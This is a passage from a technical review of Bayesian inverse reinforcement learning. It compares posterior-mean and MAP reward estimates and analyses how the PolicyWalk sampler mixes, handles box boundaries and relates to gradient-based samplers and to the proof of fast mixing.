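The theorem is about the average loss over all rewards in the posterior, whereas the chain measures the loss under one of them. A policy can have a low average loss without agreeing with the expert or being optimal under any single reward. Suppose a learner must choose once among three actions, and two rewards are equally likely. Under the first, the actions earn 1, 0 and 0.6; under the second, they earn 0, 1 and 0.6. The mean rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the learner takes the third action, although it is not the best under either reward. Its average loss is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for each of the other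 actions.

The posterior gives some probability to rewards that contradict the demonstrations, because a softmax expert sometimes makes mistakes. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that knows enough can therefore earn more than the expert, by always taking the action that the expert only usually takes. Departing from a demonstrated action can be an improvement or an error, depending on whether the softmax parameter α describes the expert correctly.

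In the chain, a modest amount of probability on such rewards is enough to mislead the mean. Suppose, as a simplification, that the posterior density takes one constant value inside the region where the expert's policy is optimal and a lower constant value outside it. The region is a triangle that fills 13% of the square of possible rewards. The average reward is (0.086, 0.667) inside the triangle and (0.561, 0.475) outside it, with R(s1) listed first. If q is the posterior probability of the triangle, the overall mean stays within it when

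0.086q + 0.561(1 - q) ≤ 0.258 [0.667q + 0.475(1 - q)]

which requires q to be at least 0.84. A learner who is 80% sure that the expert's policy is optimal would thus plan a different one. Under an actual softmax likelihood, the outside rewards closest to the boundary would count for more than distant ones, so the required probability would probably be lower.

The conflict disappears under a hard feasibility constraint, which gives zero weight to every reward that makes a demonstrated action suboptimal. Choi and Kim write the condition for a policy to be optimal as linear inequalities in the rewards. The rewards that satisfy these inequalities form a convex region, and so do those that also lie in the box. A convex region contains the average of any of its members, so the posterior mean stays inside. In the chain, the posterior mean would be (0.086, 0.667), with a ratio of 0.129.

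Convexity requires demonstrations in every state the expert goes on to visit. Suppose the learner sees only the expert's first action, which leads to a choice between end states with rewards r₁ and r₂. The alternative action leads to an end state with reward r₃ in the same number of steps. The first action is optimal if the larger of r₁ and r₂ is at least r₃. The rewards (1, -1, 0.5) and (-1, 1, 0.5) both meet this condition, but their average, (0, 0, 0.5), does not.

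A similar guarantee holds under the softmax model once the learner knows the expert's action probabilities in every state exactly. The rewards that reproduce those probabilities differ only by shaping terms, which are linear in the potential. The average over the slice of these rewards inside the box therefore belongs to the same equivalence class and has the same optimal policy. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding result for their own prior on values and advantages. If some reward in the box reproduces the expert's exact probabilities, the disagreement in the chain comes from limited data.

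The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) repeats Choi and Kim's objection that the mean may lead to a policy inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. Its account of the 2007 method omits the theorem on policy loss, so a reader could think that planning with the mean had no justification.

### Mean against MAP in the gridworlds

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates in gridworlds of 24 by 24 or 32 by 32 cells. The agent chose one of four directions, but with probability 0.3 the move failed and the agent went in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99. Each region had its own reward weight, drawn from a Gaussian with a stated variance of 0.1. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps, and the results are averages over ten such data sets.

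The weight error below is the Euclidean distance between the true and estimated weights. The value loss is how much true value the learner loses by planning with the estimated weights instead of the true ones.

| Weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
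| 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim's conclusion that MAP was consistently better than the posterior mean on both weight error and value loss holds only for the Gaussian prior. Under the uniform prior, MAP loses less value in three of four cases but has the larger weight error in every case.

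Choi and Kim's car-racing experiment used Gaussian priors and only five weights. For an expert who liked to drive fast, the true weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for high speed. The posterior mean gave 0.96 and 0.32, and the MAP estimate gave 1.00 and 0.29. The policy planned from the mean took 33.0 steps on average to reach the goal, against 24.8 for MAP and 20.4 for the expert. A small shift in the ratio of two weights can evidently change behaviour a lot. Choi and Kim do not report whether they bounded the weights here, so the posterior mean's low goal weight may or may not be another effect of truncation.

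### Worse than guessing zero

Setting every weight to zero gives a baseline for the gridworld errors. The expected squared distance from n true weights to zero is n times their variance, and the square root of this product is the typical error. Limiting the weights to between -1 and 1 lowers a variance of 0.1 only to 0.098. The table also shows the typical error if 0.1 was the standard deviation rather than the variance. Its other comparison is the typical error of a point drawn uniformly from the box, which is √(n(1/3 + 0.01)) when the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1.

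| Weights | All zeros, variance 0.1 | All zeros, standard deviation 0.1 | MAP, Gaussian prior | Random point in the box | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 4.45 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 4.7 | 5.68 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 7.0 | 8.46 |
| 256 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.62 | 9.4 | 10.50 |
| 576 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 14.1 | 13.87 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.17 | 18.8 | 18.21 |

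The Gaussian errors fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better than the stated variance. With 1,024 weights and only 500 observed steps, the estimate should barely move from zero, which would give an error of 3.17. Under the stated variance, the same 500 steps would have removed two thirds of the error. The fit is poorer with 36 weights, where a standard deviation of 0.1 would mean that the Gaussian estimates do somewhat worse than an estimate of zero.

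On either reading, both uniform-prior estimates are farther from the true weights than an all-zero estimate at every problem size, yet their value losses are often small. Maximum margin planning, a non-Bayesian method in the same comparison, shows the opposite pattern. With 36 weights, its weight error was only 0.85 but its value loss was 10.74, because estimates close to zero can still rank the regions wrongly.

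Much of the weight error must therefore lie in directions that the experts' behaviour does not reveal. Multiplying all weights by ten, raising every weight by the same amount, or changing the weight of a region that the agent would avoid anyway leaves the planned policy unchanged but can greatly increase the distance. For this reason, Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the distance. In their gridworlds, they measure value loss and how often the learned policy mispredicts the expert's actions. Some of these errors still matter to someone who wants the reward itself or plans to use it in another environment.

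Directions that the demonstrations do not reveal affect the posterior mean and the MAP estimate differently. Under a uniform prior, the gradient is zero for a weight that has no effect on the likelihood, so the MAP search leaves that weight at its starting value. With 576 and 1,024 weights, the MAP errors are within 3% of those of a random point in the box. A search that started at random and left most weights near their starting values would produce errors like these, but Choi and Kim do not report how they initialized theirs. With 36 weights, the error is well above that of a random point, which fits better with weights that grew towards the faces of the box, where the posterior density is highest.

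The posterior mean should not have this problem. A weight that the data do not inform stays uniform between -1 and 1, so its exact posterior mean is zero. The demonstrations can still give the other weights the wrong size, because the box is far wider than the spread of the true weights. Alternatively, the error in the uniform-prior means may have arisen because the sampler had not run long enough. The average of m independent draws from the box has a standard deviation of 0.58/√m in each weight. If all the error came from sampling, the four values would correspond to between one and two independent draws. That is an extreme assumption, but even if sampling caused only part of the error, the estimates would be poor evidence about the true posterior mean.

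There are independent reasons to suspect the sampler. Choi and Kim report that it took much longer to converge than their gradient method, and they give no results for it with 576 or 1,024 weights. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) explain that such samplers either reject many large jumps or make small ones that leave successive samples closely correlated. The 2015 comparison again found lower value losses for MAP, but it has the same weakness, because Choi and Kim stopped the sampler after 20,000 iterations while letting the gradient methods run until they converged.

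### The case for each estimate

Ramachandran and Amir considered MAP in 2007 and argued that the posterior's mean represents it better than its highest point, because the posterior typically has several peaks. They also noted that the mean minimizes expected squared error in the rewards. A uniform prior strengthens their argument, because the highest point then depends on the bounds or, along a flat direction, on where the search began.

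Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean mainly because it averages over infinitely many rewards that contradict the expert. The weight of those rewards depends on α, however, and their later work suggests that α was too low. In the 2015 gridworlds, the experts behaved optimally and the standard method assumed α = 1. When Choi and Kim had the algorithm estimate α along with the mean and variance of the prior, the estimate of α was much higher and the losses fell. A higher α would also reduce the weight of contradictory rewards in the posterior mean. MAP is still attractive when α is uncertain or sampling is too slow. Brown and colleagues, who use a uniform prior, present both the MAP and the mean reward as estimates one can get from the same samples.

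### Planning with the whole posterior

The mean and the MAP reward are single points, so neither shows how much the learner could lose. By the theorem, the mean is sufficient for expected return, but other aims require more of the posterior. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues consider a learner who wants the loss to stay below ε with probability at least 1 - δ. In the earlier choice among three actions, the action that earns 0.6 under both rewards is certain to keep the loss below ε = 0.5. It never keeps the loss below ε = 0.3, while each of the other two does so half the time. During learning, their algorithm takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, which here would be either of the two actions that are not optimal under the mean reward.

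In their 2026 paper on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues tested a cautious criterion, the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. They generated 100 gridworlds of 8 by 8 cells with Gaussian rewards and gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each. The returns below use a long-running sampler as the reference posterior and are scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100 under the true reward. A return averaged over other rewards can exceed 100.

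| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned from the posterior mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Planned for the worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | -4.1 |

The last row shows the same split as the five-state chain. The truly optimal policy has a low expected return under the posterior, because it crosses states that the demonstrations never covered and that might have negative rewards. The policy planned from the mean has the highest expected return under the posterior, as the theorem requires. Caution made almost no difference to the true return here, but with the faster variational approximation it lowered it from 70.8 to 66.9.

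Under a box prior, a cautious policy would also depend heavily on R_max. Suppose a learner must choose between a known reward c and a state about which the demonstrations provide no information. The state's reward is uniform between -R_max and R_max, so a learner that plans with the mean, which is zero, avoids the state only if c is positive. A cautious learner that plans with the average of the worst 10% of values, which lie between -R_max and -0.8R_max, treats the reward as -0.9R_max. It therefore accepts any known penalty smaller than 0.9R_max to avoid the state, and doubling R_max doubles the largest penalty it will accept.

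## How PolicyWalk moves on a grid, and the effect of step size

Users of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually see only samples from the posterior, and the sampler can add its own boundary effects. PolicyWalk is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It moves from reward to reward so that, in the long run, the time it spends at each point is proportional to the posterior density there.

### The algorithm line by line

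Ramachandran and Amir adapted PolicyWalk from GridWalk, a general sampler that moves between the intersections of a grid with spacing δ. Applied directly to rewards, GridWalk would have to solve the decision process at every step, because the density depends on Q*. PolicyWalk avoids most of that work by storing the optimal policy π along with the current reward R.

1. Pick a random grid point R.
2. Find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
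3. Pick one of R's neighbours, R', uniformly at random. In the usual reading, neighbours differ by δ in a single entry.
4. Compute the Q values of π under R' for all states and actions.
5. If some action has a higher value than the one π prescribes, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise π is still optimal, and step 4 has already produced Q*.
6. Divide the posterior density at R' by the density at R. Move to R' with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds one. Otherwise stay at R and keep the old policy.

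The chain repeats steps 3 to 6. The 2007 listing returns only the last R, but estimating the posterior mean involves averaging all the points along the way, counting a point again each time the chain stays there.

Step 4 takes little computation because the values of a fixed policy are sums of the rewards, weighted by expected discounted visits. A program that stores these weights can update all the values without solving any equations, and it needs new weights only when the policy changes.

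One full step in the two-state process with actions "stay" and "move" starts from R = (0.4, 0.4), with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a current policy that goes to state 2 and stays there. The chain proposes R' = (0.5, 0.4). Under the current policy, state 2 is then worth 4 and state 1 is worth 4.1, but staying in state 1 for one step before moving would be worth 4.19. Policy iteration therefore runs and returns the policy that goes to state 1 and stays there. If α = 1 and all ten demonstrations headed for state 2, each has probability 0.5 under R and 0.478 under R', so the chain accepts the proposal with probability (0.478/0.5)^10, or about 0.63.

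Policy iteration rarely runs in this process. Without demonstrations and with 41 grid points per axis, the two rewards are equal 1/41 of the time, and half of the moves from there favour the other state, so about one proposal in 82 changes the policy. Ramachandran and Amir add that the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

### Small steps

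A small δ makes each move safe but short. To see the cost, ignore the demonstrations, so that the target is uniform over the grid, and suppose that the chain rejects moves out of the box. Number the m points on one axis from 1 to m. Each time the chain selects an entry, it moves that entry up or down with equal probability. The slowest pattern to fade is half a cosine wave across the box, cos(π(j - ½)/m) at point j. Averaging this function over the two possible moves from j gives

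½ cos(π(j + ½)/m) + ½ cos(π(j - 3/2)/m) = cos(π/m) cos(π(j - ½)/m)

so each move shrinks the pattern by the factor cos(π/m). The same holds at the two end points, where one of the moves is to stay. The chain selects a given entry in only one proposal out of n, so the pattern shrinks by a factor of e in about

n / (1 - cos(π/m))

proposals. This number is the relaxation time. The mixing time is several times longer, since one relaxation time still leaves more than a third of the initial error.

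For n = 100 and R_max = 1, the formula gives the following values.

| Grid step δ | Points per axis m | Relaxation time (proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 520 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 9,000 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 34,000 |
| 0.025 | 81 | 133,000 |

Halving δ from 0.05 to 0.025 makes the chain 3.9 times slower. The factor approaches four for small steps because the distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of moves, so an entry that takes steps half as long needs four times as many to get equally far. With δ = 0.05, the 20,000 iterations at which Choi and Kim stopped their sampler in 2015 would be less than one relaxation time for a hundred rewards, even without any data.

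### Ridges and large steps

Demonstrations usually rule out the large δ that looks best in the table. They constrain the differences between rewards but not a constant added to all of them, so the posterior forms a long, narrow ridge. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, so every step moves it sideways off the ridge.

In the process with one state and two actions, with α = 1 and R_max = 1, if the expert chose each action 5,000 times, the difference d = r_a - r_b has a posterior standard deviation of 1/√(10,000 × ¼) = 0.02. The choices don't constrain the average of the two rewards, so the posterior forms a ridge along the diagonal of the square, up to 2√2, or about 2.8, long. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues found similar shapes in a three-by-three gridworld, where some pairs of rewards were tightly correlated and the plots of joint samples had sharp edges.

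Each move changes d by δ. Relative to its value at d = 0, the density at d is

cosh(d/2)^(-10,000) ≈ exp(-d²/(2 × 0.02²))

With δ = 0.1, the chance of accepting a move off the diagonal is about 4 in a million, so the chain stays at its starting point for a quarter of a million proposals on average. With δ = 0.5, it would never move in practice.

In equilibrium, the flow in each direction between two neighbouring values of d is half the probability of the less likely value. Adding both flows over all neighbouring pairs gives the total probability of every value except the most likely, d = 0. The average acceptance rate A is therefore the share of time the chain spends off the diagonal, where d ≠ 0.

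Each accepted move also changes the level by δ/2, up or down with equal probability whichever way d moves. The level is thus a random walk with steps of δ/2, which it takes with probability A, over a range of length 2. Replacing 1 - cos(x) by x²/2 in the earlier formula gives a relaxation time of

32 / (π² A δ²) ≈ 3.2 / (A δ²)

| Grid step δ | Acceptance rate | Relaxation time (proposals) |
|---|---|---|
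| 0.1 | 0.0007% | 43 million |
| 0.05 | 8% | 16,000 |
| 0.04 | 21% | 9,500 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 13,500 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 40,500 |

The best step is about twice the standard deviation of d. Without demonstrations, a sampler with two rewards and δ = 0.5 would have a relaxation time of 10 proposals, so the data have made the sampler about 900 times slower. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the width of the ridge, which halves the best step and makes the chain another four times slower.

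The chain mixes more slowly when there are more reward entries. If the data tie n rewards together, an accepted move changes their average by only δ/n, and the relaxation time grows roughly like n². With a hundred such rewards, δ = 0.04 and half of all moves accepted, the relaxation time is about ten million proposals.

A coarse grid can also miss a thin ridge. Suppose the expert chose a in 5,125 of the 10,000 observations, which d = 0.05 fits best. On a grid with δ = 0.1, the nearest values are 0 and 0.1, each 2.5 standard deviations from 0.05. The posterior on the grid puts almost exactly half its mass on each, so the average difference is right even though every sample fits the data poorly.

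### Why a slow chain looks certain

A chain that has explored only a short stretch of the ridge gives no obvious sign of it. Return to the expert who chose each action 5,000 times, and run the chain for 1,000 proposals with δ = 0.01, starting on the ridge. It accepts 80% of its moves, which looks healthy, and it quickly finds the right spread for d. Over the whole run, however, the mean squared change in the level is

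1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01²/4 = 0.02

The variance among the points of a random walk is on average a sixth of the mean squared distance between its start and end. Here that mean squared distance is 0.02, so the samples of the level have a standard deviation of about √(0.02/6) = 0.058. Under the true posterior, the level is almost uniform between -1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

A user who trusts this run would report both rewards ten times more precisely than the data allow, and the reported values would be near the chain's starting point. Under the box prior, the average member of an equivalence class has a midrange of zero, but samples from a short run may be far from that average. If the user then plans in a process where episodes can end, the starting point may determine whether the agent ends the episode early.

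Running several chains from different starting points reveals the problem. The usual diagnostic is the potential scale reduction factor, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The levels of random starting points in the square have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the factor for runs like this one would be about √(1 + 0.41²/0.058²), or 7. Bajgar and colleagues got values of at most 1.01 for every reward with the gradient-based samplers described below.

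A small change to the algorithm would remove this ridge. The chain can occasionally add the same amount c to all entries, drawing c uniformly from the multiples of δ that keep every entry inside the box. Neither the likelihood nor the optimal policy changes, so the chain can accept every such move without recomputing either. One such move redraws the level from its exact distribution. The same method works for other kinds of shaping that leave the likelihood unchanged, although the allowed range is harder to compute.

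### Exact ties

In the continuous box, two rewards are exactly equal with probability zero. On a grid with m points per axis, the probability is 1/m, or 2.4% for m = 41. A hundred rewards form 4,950 pairs, so a sample from the 41-point grid contains about 121 tied pairs on average.

Some policies, such as "always move" and "always stay" in the two-state process, are optimal only at ties. The grid raises the prior share of rewards that make them optimal from zero to 2.4%.

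Demonstrations can increase the probability of ties much further. For the expert who chose two actions equally often, the posterior probability of an exact tie is one minus the acceptance rate in the table above. It is 20% for δ = 0.01, 92% for δ = 0.05 and above 99.999% for δ = 0.1. The data show only that any preference is small, but the grid with δ = 0.05 has no small preferences other than zero, so someone reading its samples might conclude that the expert is probably indifferent between the actions.

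PolicyWalk's record of the optimal policy shows only part of this effect, because the policy changes only when another action is strictly better. At a tie, the chain keeps its current policy. In the two-state process, it would record "always stay" only if it started at a tie and policy iteration happened to return that policy. A user who instead lists every optimal policy for each sample will find all four at every tie.

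### What happens at the walls

The 2007 listing does not specify what to do when a neighbour lies outside the box. It refers to the grid on the whole space of reward vectors, although picking a random starting point requires a bounded region. There are at least four ways to handle such a neighbour, and some of them sample the wrong distribution.

**Rejecting the move.** The prior is zero outside the box, so the ratio in step 6 is zero for any move that leaves it, and the chain stays where it is. This is correct, and it happens automatically if the program evaluates the prior. Ramachandran and Amir remark in a proof that one can ignore the uniform prior when sampling because it is the same at all points, but it is constant only inside the box. With the full softmax, if a program omits the prior, the level of the rewards can drift without limit.

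When a proposal is rejected, the sampler must also count the current point again. If the target is uniform, a program that records only accepted moves visits each point in proportion to its number of neighbours inside the box, so it underweights points on the faces.

If a move is reflected, an entry that would land a distance x beyond the wall lands a distance x inside it instead. This is correct for continuous moves, because the chance of going from one point to another is the same in both directions. On a grid whose outermost points lie on the walls, the two chances can differ. From R_max, both the upward and the downward move lead to R_max - δ, while only half of the moves from R_max - δ lead back. A grid point's weight is therefore halved for each entry that lies on a wall. These weights are wrong for a uniform distribution over grid points, but they approximate a uniform distribution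 over the continuous box better than equal weights do, since only half of an outermost point's grid cell lies inside the box.

Step 3 can be read as picking uniformly from the neighbours that lie inside the box. An interior point has 2n neighbours, a point with j entries at their limits has 2n - j, and a corner has n. Without a correction, each point's weight is proportional to its posterior density times its number of neighbours, so corners get half the weight they should relative to interior points. To correct this, the program can multiply the acceptance ratio by the number of neighbours of R and divide by the number for R'. With a hundred entries, the error for a typical entry is about 0.5%. The error matters most in small problems where the posterior sits in a corner, as it does when a two-action expert is more consistent than the box allows.

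**Clipping the move.** The program sets any entry beyond the wall to the wall itself. On a grid with single steps, an entry at R_max that tries to go up simply stays, so clipping is the same as rejecting and does no harm. With continuous moves it puts false probability on the faces. Suppose the target is uniform and each move adds a random amount between -h and h to an entry. An entry on a wall leaves it half the time, and one at a distance y < h from the wall jumps onto it with probability (h - y)/(2h). Let p be the probability of being on that wall, and take the density next to it to be 1/(2R_max). In equilibrium, arrivals balance departures:

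p/2 = (1/(2R_max)) ∫₀^h (h - y)/(2h) dy = h/(8R_max)

This gives p = h/(4R_max), or 2.5% for h = 0.1R_max. The true figure is about 2% at each boundary, because clipping also lowers the density nearby. With a hundred entries, a typical sample has about four rewards at exactly plus or minus R_max, where a correct sampler would have none. A user could easily mistake these rewards for evidence that the expert has extreme preferences.

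Sahu's *Bayesian Inverse RL* (2022) documents a public implementation adapted from an earlier code repository and tested on Frozen Lake, a small gridworld. The implementation draws its starting rewards from grid points, and its proposal function takes the current rewards, the step size and the maximum reward as arguments. These arguments are enough to keep rewards inside the box, but the documentation does not specify which boundary rule the program uses. If the function changes one entry by a single step, rejecting moves that leave the box and clipping them to the boundary would give the same samples, but choosing only among neighbours inside the box would not.

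### From the grid to gradient samplers

More recent work has largely dropped the grid. Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk in 2024, which proposes Q* values instead of rewards. Going from rewards to Q* requires planning, but going back takes one application of the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) - γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') max_a' Q*(s', a')

The program evaluates the prior at this reward and the likelihood at the proposed Q* values. If rewards depend only on the state, it proposes state values instead.

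This calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. That method treats the current point as a particle, gives it a random push, and lets the slope of the log posterior steer it for many small steps before proposing a new sample. The slope keeps the particle on a ridge, so it can travel far along the ridge, which single-entry moves cannot do. A variant, the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), ends each trajectory when it starts to double back.

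To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also built PolicyWalk-HMC, which applies Hamiltonian Monte Carlo directly to the rewards. When computing the slope, they treated the optimal policy as fixed, because small changes in the reward almost never change it. They then measured how many seconds each method needed per effective sample, meaning a set of correlated samples as informative as one independent draw.

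| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With nine states, using the gradient hardly helped. With 144, PolicyWalk took 13 times as long as PolicyWalk-HMC and 320 times as long as ValueWalk. Going from 36 to 144 states made PolicyWalk 27 times slower per effective sample, whereas the number of proposals needed on a flat target would grow only fourfold. Ridges in the target and slower planning probably account for the rest of the slowdown, though the comparison does not separate their effects. A different grid step size would also have given different figures.

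On the nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues drew a million samples with PolicyWalk and a thousand with ValueWalk, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets of posterior samples for any of the nine rewards. They used independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 and, in continuous control tasks, Gaussian process priors, which make similar states likely to have similar rewards. None of these priors is bounded, so the results do not show how any of the samplers behaves under a box prior.

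ValueWalk's change of variables needs a correction factor because equal volumes of Q* values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. The factor is a determinant that depends only on the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference, but it could matter when the factor varies between optimal policies. For state rewards in a deterministic process, the factor is a product with one term, 1 - γ^c, for every separate loop of c states in which the optimal policy can end up. In the two-state process, apart from ties, there are two possible optimal policies, and each ends up staying in a single state. The factor is therefore 1 - γ = 0.1 for both, and leaving it out changes nothing. If the optimal policy had one such state for some rewards and two for others, the factors would be 0.1 and 0.01, and leaving them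 out would make the second group ten times too probable relative to the first.

Bajgar and colleagues still used ValueWalk in 2026 to compute the reference posterior in their gridworld tests, though they observe that such samplers work poorly beyond small environments. Their variational method fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling it. It models correlations between Q* values, partly because constant shifts leave the likelihood unchanged, and a method that treated the values as independent could not represent the resulting ridge.

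### Hard walls and gradients

Recent papers still use uniform priors and the name PolicyWalk. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) study which demonstrations a learner should request. One of their environments is a six-by-six gridworld with three types of obstacle, whose rewards have independent uniform priors between -100 and 0. They report using PolicyWalk for this environment, but with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS, which follow a continuous trajectory instead of moving to a random neighbour on a grid. Bajgar and colleagues do the same in their 2025 paper on reliable apprentice policies, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples. Both papers in effect use PolicyWalk-HMC, so results about the 2007 grid walk do not carry over to them.

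The earlier of these studies found that ValueWalk worked well where every state had its own Gaussian reward but was unsuitable for the obstacle environment, probably because that environment has 36 states but only three unknown rewards. Most combinations of state values would contradict the rewards the learner already knows, so a sampler that moves freely among values would almost never propose a permitted combination.

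A uniform prior also makes sampling harder for gradient-based methods. Its density is constant inside the box and zero outside, so its gradient doesn't indicate when a wall is near. Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo rejects a trajectory that ends outside the box, while NUTS stops extending the trajectory and chooses among earlier points. Both samplers tend to shorten their steps during warm-up as a result.

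How often this happens depends on the number of rewards, because a gradient sampler moves all of them at once. Suppose the posterior is flat and a trajectory changes each entry by a distance ℓ, up or down. One entry stays inside with probability 1 - ℓ/(2R_max), and all n do with probability

(1 - ℓ/(2R_max))^n

With three rewards, a move that shifts every reward by ℓ = 0.5R_max from a uniformly random point has a 42% chance of staying inside the box, which is tolerable. With a hundred rewards, the chance is 8% even for a shift of 0.05R_max. PolicyWalk with δ = 0.05R_max changes one reward at a time, so it loses only one proposal in 41 to the walls. It moves poorly along ridges, however, where simple gradient samplers do better despite their trouble with walls.

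One remedy is to reflect the particle by reversing its motion in the entry that hits the wall. Another is to remove the walls by a change of variables. Write each reward as

r = R_max tanh(y/2)

so that y can be any real number. The uniform prior for r then becomes a smooth bell-shaped density for y, exp(-y)/(1 + exp(-y))², with a standard deviation of 1.8. Pyro, the software library that Bajgar and colleagues used for the 2025 paper, can apply transformations of this kind automatically to variables with a limited range.

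The change of variables works well when the posterior is concentrated near a boundary. If the distance from r to R_max is exponentially distributed with a tiny mean, y is large, but its standard deviation is about 1.3 however small that mean is. A reward near the boundary therefore has a similar spread in y to a reward about which the data are uninformative, so the same step size suits both.

Ridges become less regular in y, though. A small change in r produces a change in y that is 2R_max/(R_max² - r²) times as large. For R_max = 1, this factor is 2 at r = 0 and about 100 at r = 0.99. The two-action expert's ridge is therefore about 50 times wider near its ends than in the middle, and the step size has to suit the narrow middle.

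The program must also include the bell-shaped density in the posterior. Leaving it out amounts to using a flat prior on y, which has an infinite integral. If the data do not inform a reward, its samples then drift towards plus or minus R_max. This would look like strong evidence of extreme preferences, but it would come entirely from the missing density.

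## The proof of fast mixing and the box size it requires

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes quickly under the box prior if the box is small enough. Their Theorem 4 covers a process with N states and R_max = O(1/N), that is, at most a constant divided by N. PolicyWalk then needs O(N² log(1/ε)) steps to bring the distribution of its current point within ε of the posterior. The proof contains several errors, all of them repairable, but the repaired theorem is useful only when the box is so small that the demonstrations leave the posterior close to the prior.

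### The lemma on nearly log-concave functions

The proof rests on a lemma that Ramachandran and Amir take from Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*. It concerns a positive function F on a cube in n dimensions, where every coordinate lies between -d and d. Write f = ln F. The lemma requires two constants, L and B, such that for all points x and y in the cube and all λ between 0 and 1

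|f(x) - f(y)| ≤ L max_j |x_j - y_j|

f(λx + (1 - λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 - λ)f(y) - B

L measures how steep f is, and B measures how far it departs from concavity. (The 2007 paper calls them α and β.) If B = 0, f is concave, and F cannot have two separate peaks. A positive B allows two equal peaks with a valley between them, where F is lower by a factor of up to e^B. Under these conditions, the lemma promises that a grid walk mixes in

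O(n² d² L² e^(2B) log(1/ε))

steps. The exponential factor reflects the valleys, because a walk with short steps has to cross points that it rarely visits.

A similar bound holds for hit-and-run, a sampler that jumps to a random point along a random line. Belloni, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing*, compare a function of this kind with a nearby log-concave one and show that the departure from log-concavity can reduce the walk's conductance by a factor of e^(3B). Conductance is the chance of leaving the hardest-to-leave region in one step. The bound on the number of steps depends on the inverse square of the conductance, so it grows like e^(6B).

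### The missing grid step

The lemma cannot hold for every grid step δ, because its bound does not contain δ and halving a small δ makes a grid walk about four times slower. Without demonstrations, for example, the target is flat, so L = 0 and B = 0, and the bound is zero steps. The actual relaxation time for a hundred rewards is then about 9,000 proposals with 21 grid points per axis and about 820,000 with 201.

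Later papers give the missing condition. *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion* (Kook and Vempala, 2024) reports that Applegate and Kannan made the grid so fine that the function changed by at most a small constant within each cell. They then used rejection sampling to turn the final grid point into a point of the surrounding cube. PolicyWalk omits the rejection step, so even a perfectly mixed chain samples only the grid version of the posterior. *A Randomized Algorithm to Optimize over Certain Convex Sets* (Kannan, Mount and Tayur, 1994) applies the same technique to an optimization problem and sets an explicit upper limit on the size of the cubes. The limit is smaller for steeper functions.

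Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, analyse the same walk for log-concave functions and suggest a δ of order 1/L. Their convergence time is proportional to n × diameter²/δ². A cube with sides of length 2d has diameter 2d√n, so setting δ = 1/L gives

n (2d√n)² L² = 4n²d²L²

This matches the lemma's bound apart from the constant and the factor e^(2B). So the lemma's factor d²L² is, up to a constant, the square of the number of grid points per axis.

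Ramachandran and Amir cite Vempala (2005), *Geometric Random Walks*, for the grid walk itself. That survey defines the walk with δ as an explicit parameter and reports that it mixes fast for log-concave densities of bounded steepness from a "warm start", a starting distribution that gives no region more than a constant multiple of its target probability. The survey's detailed proofs cover a different walk, the ball walk, which jumps to a random point in a small ball. Vempala also credits Applegate and Kannan with a result about the ball walk, but Frieze and Kannan describe Applegate and Kannan's method as a grid walk, as do Kook and Vempala.

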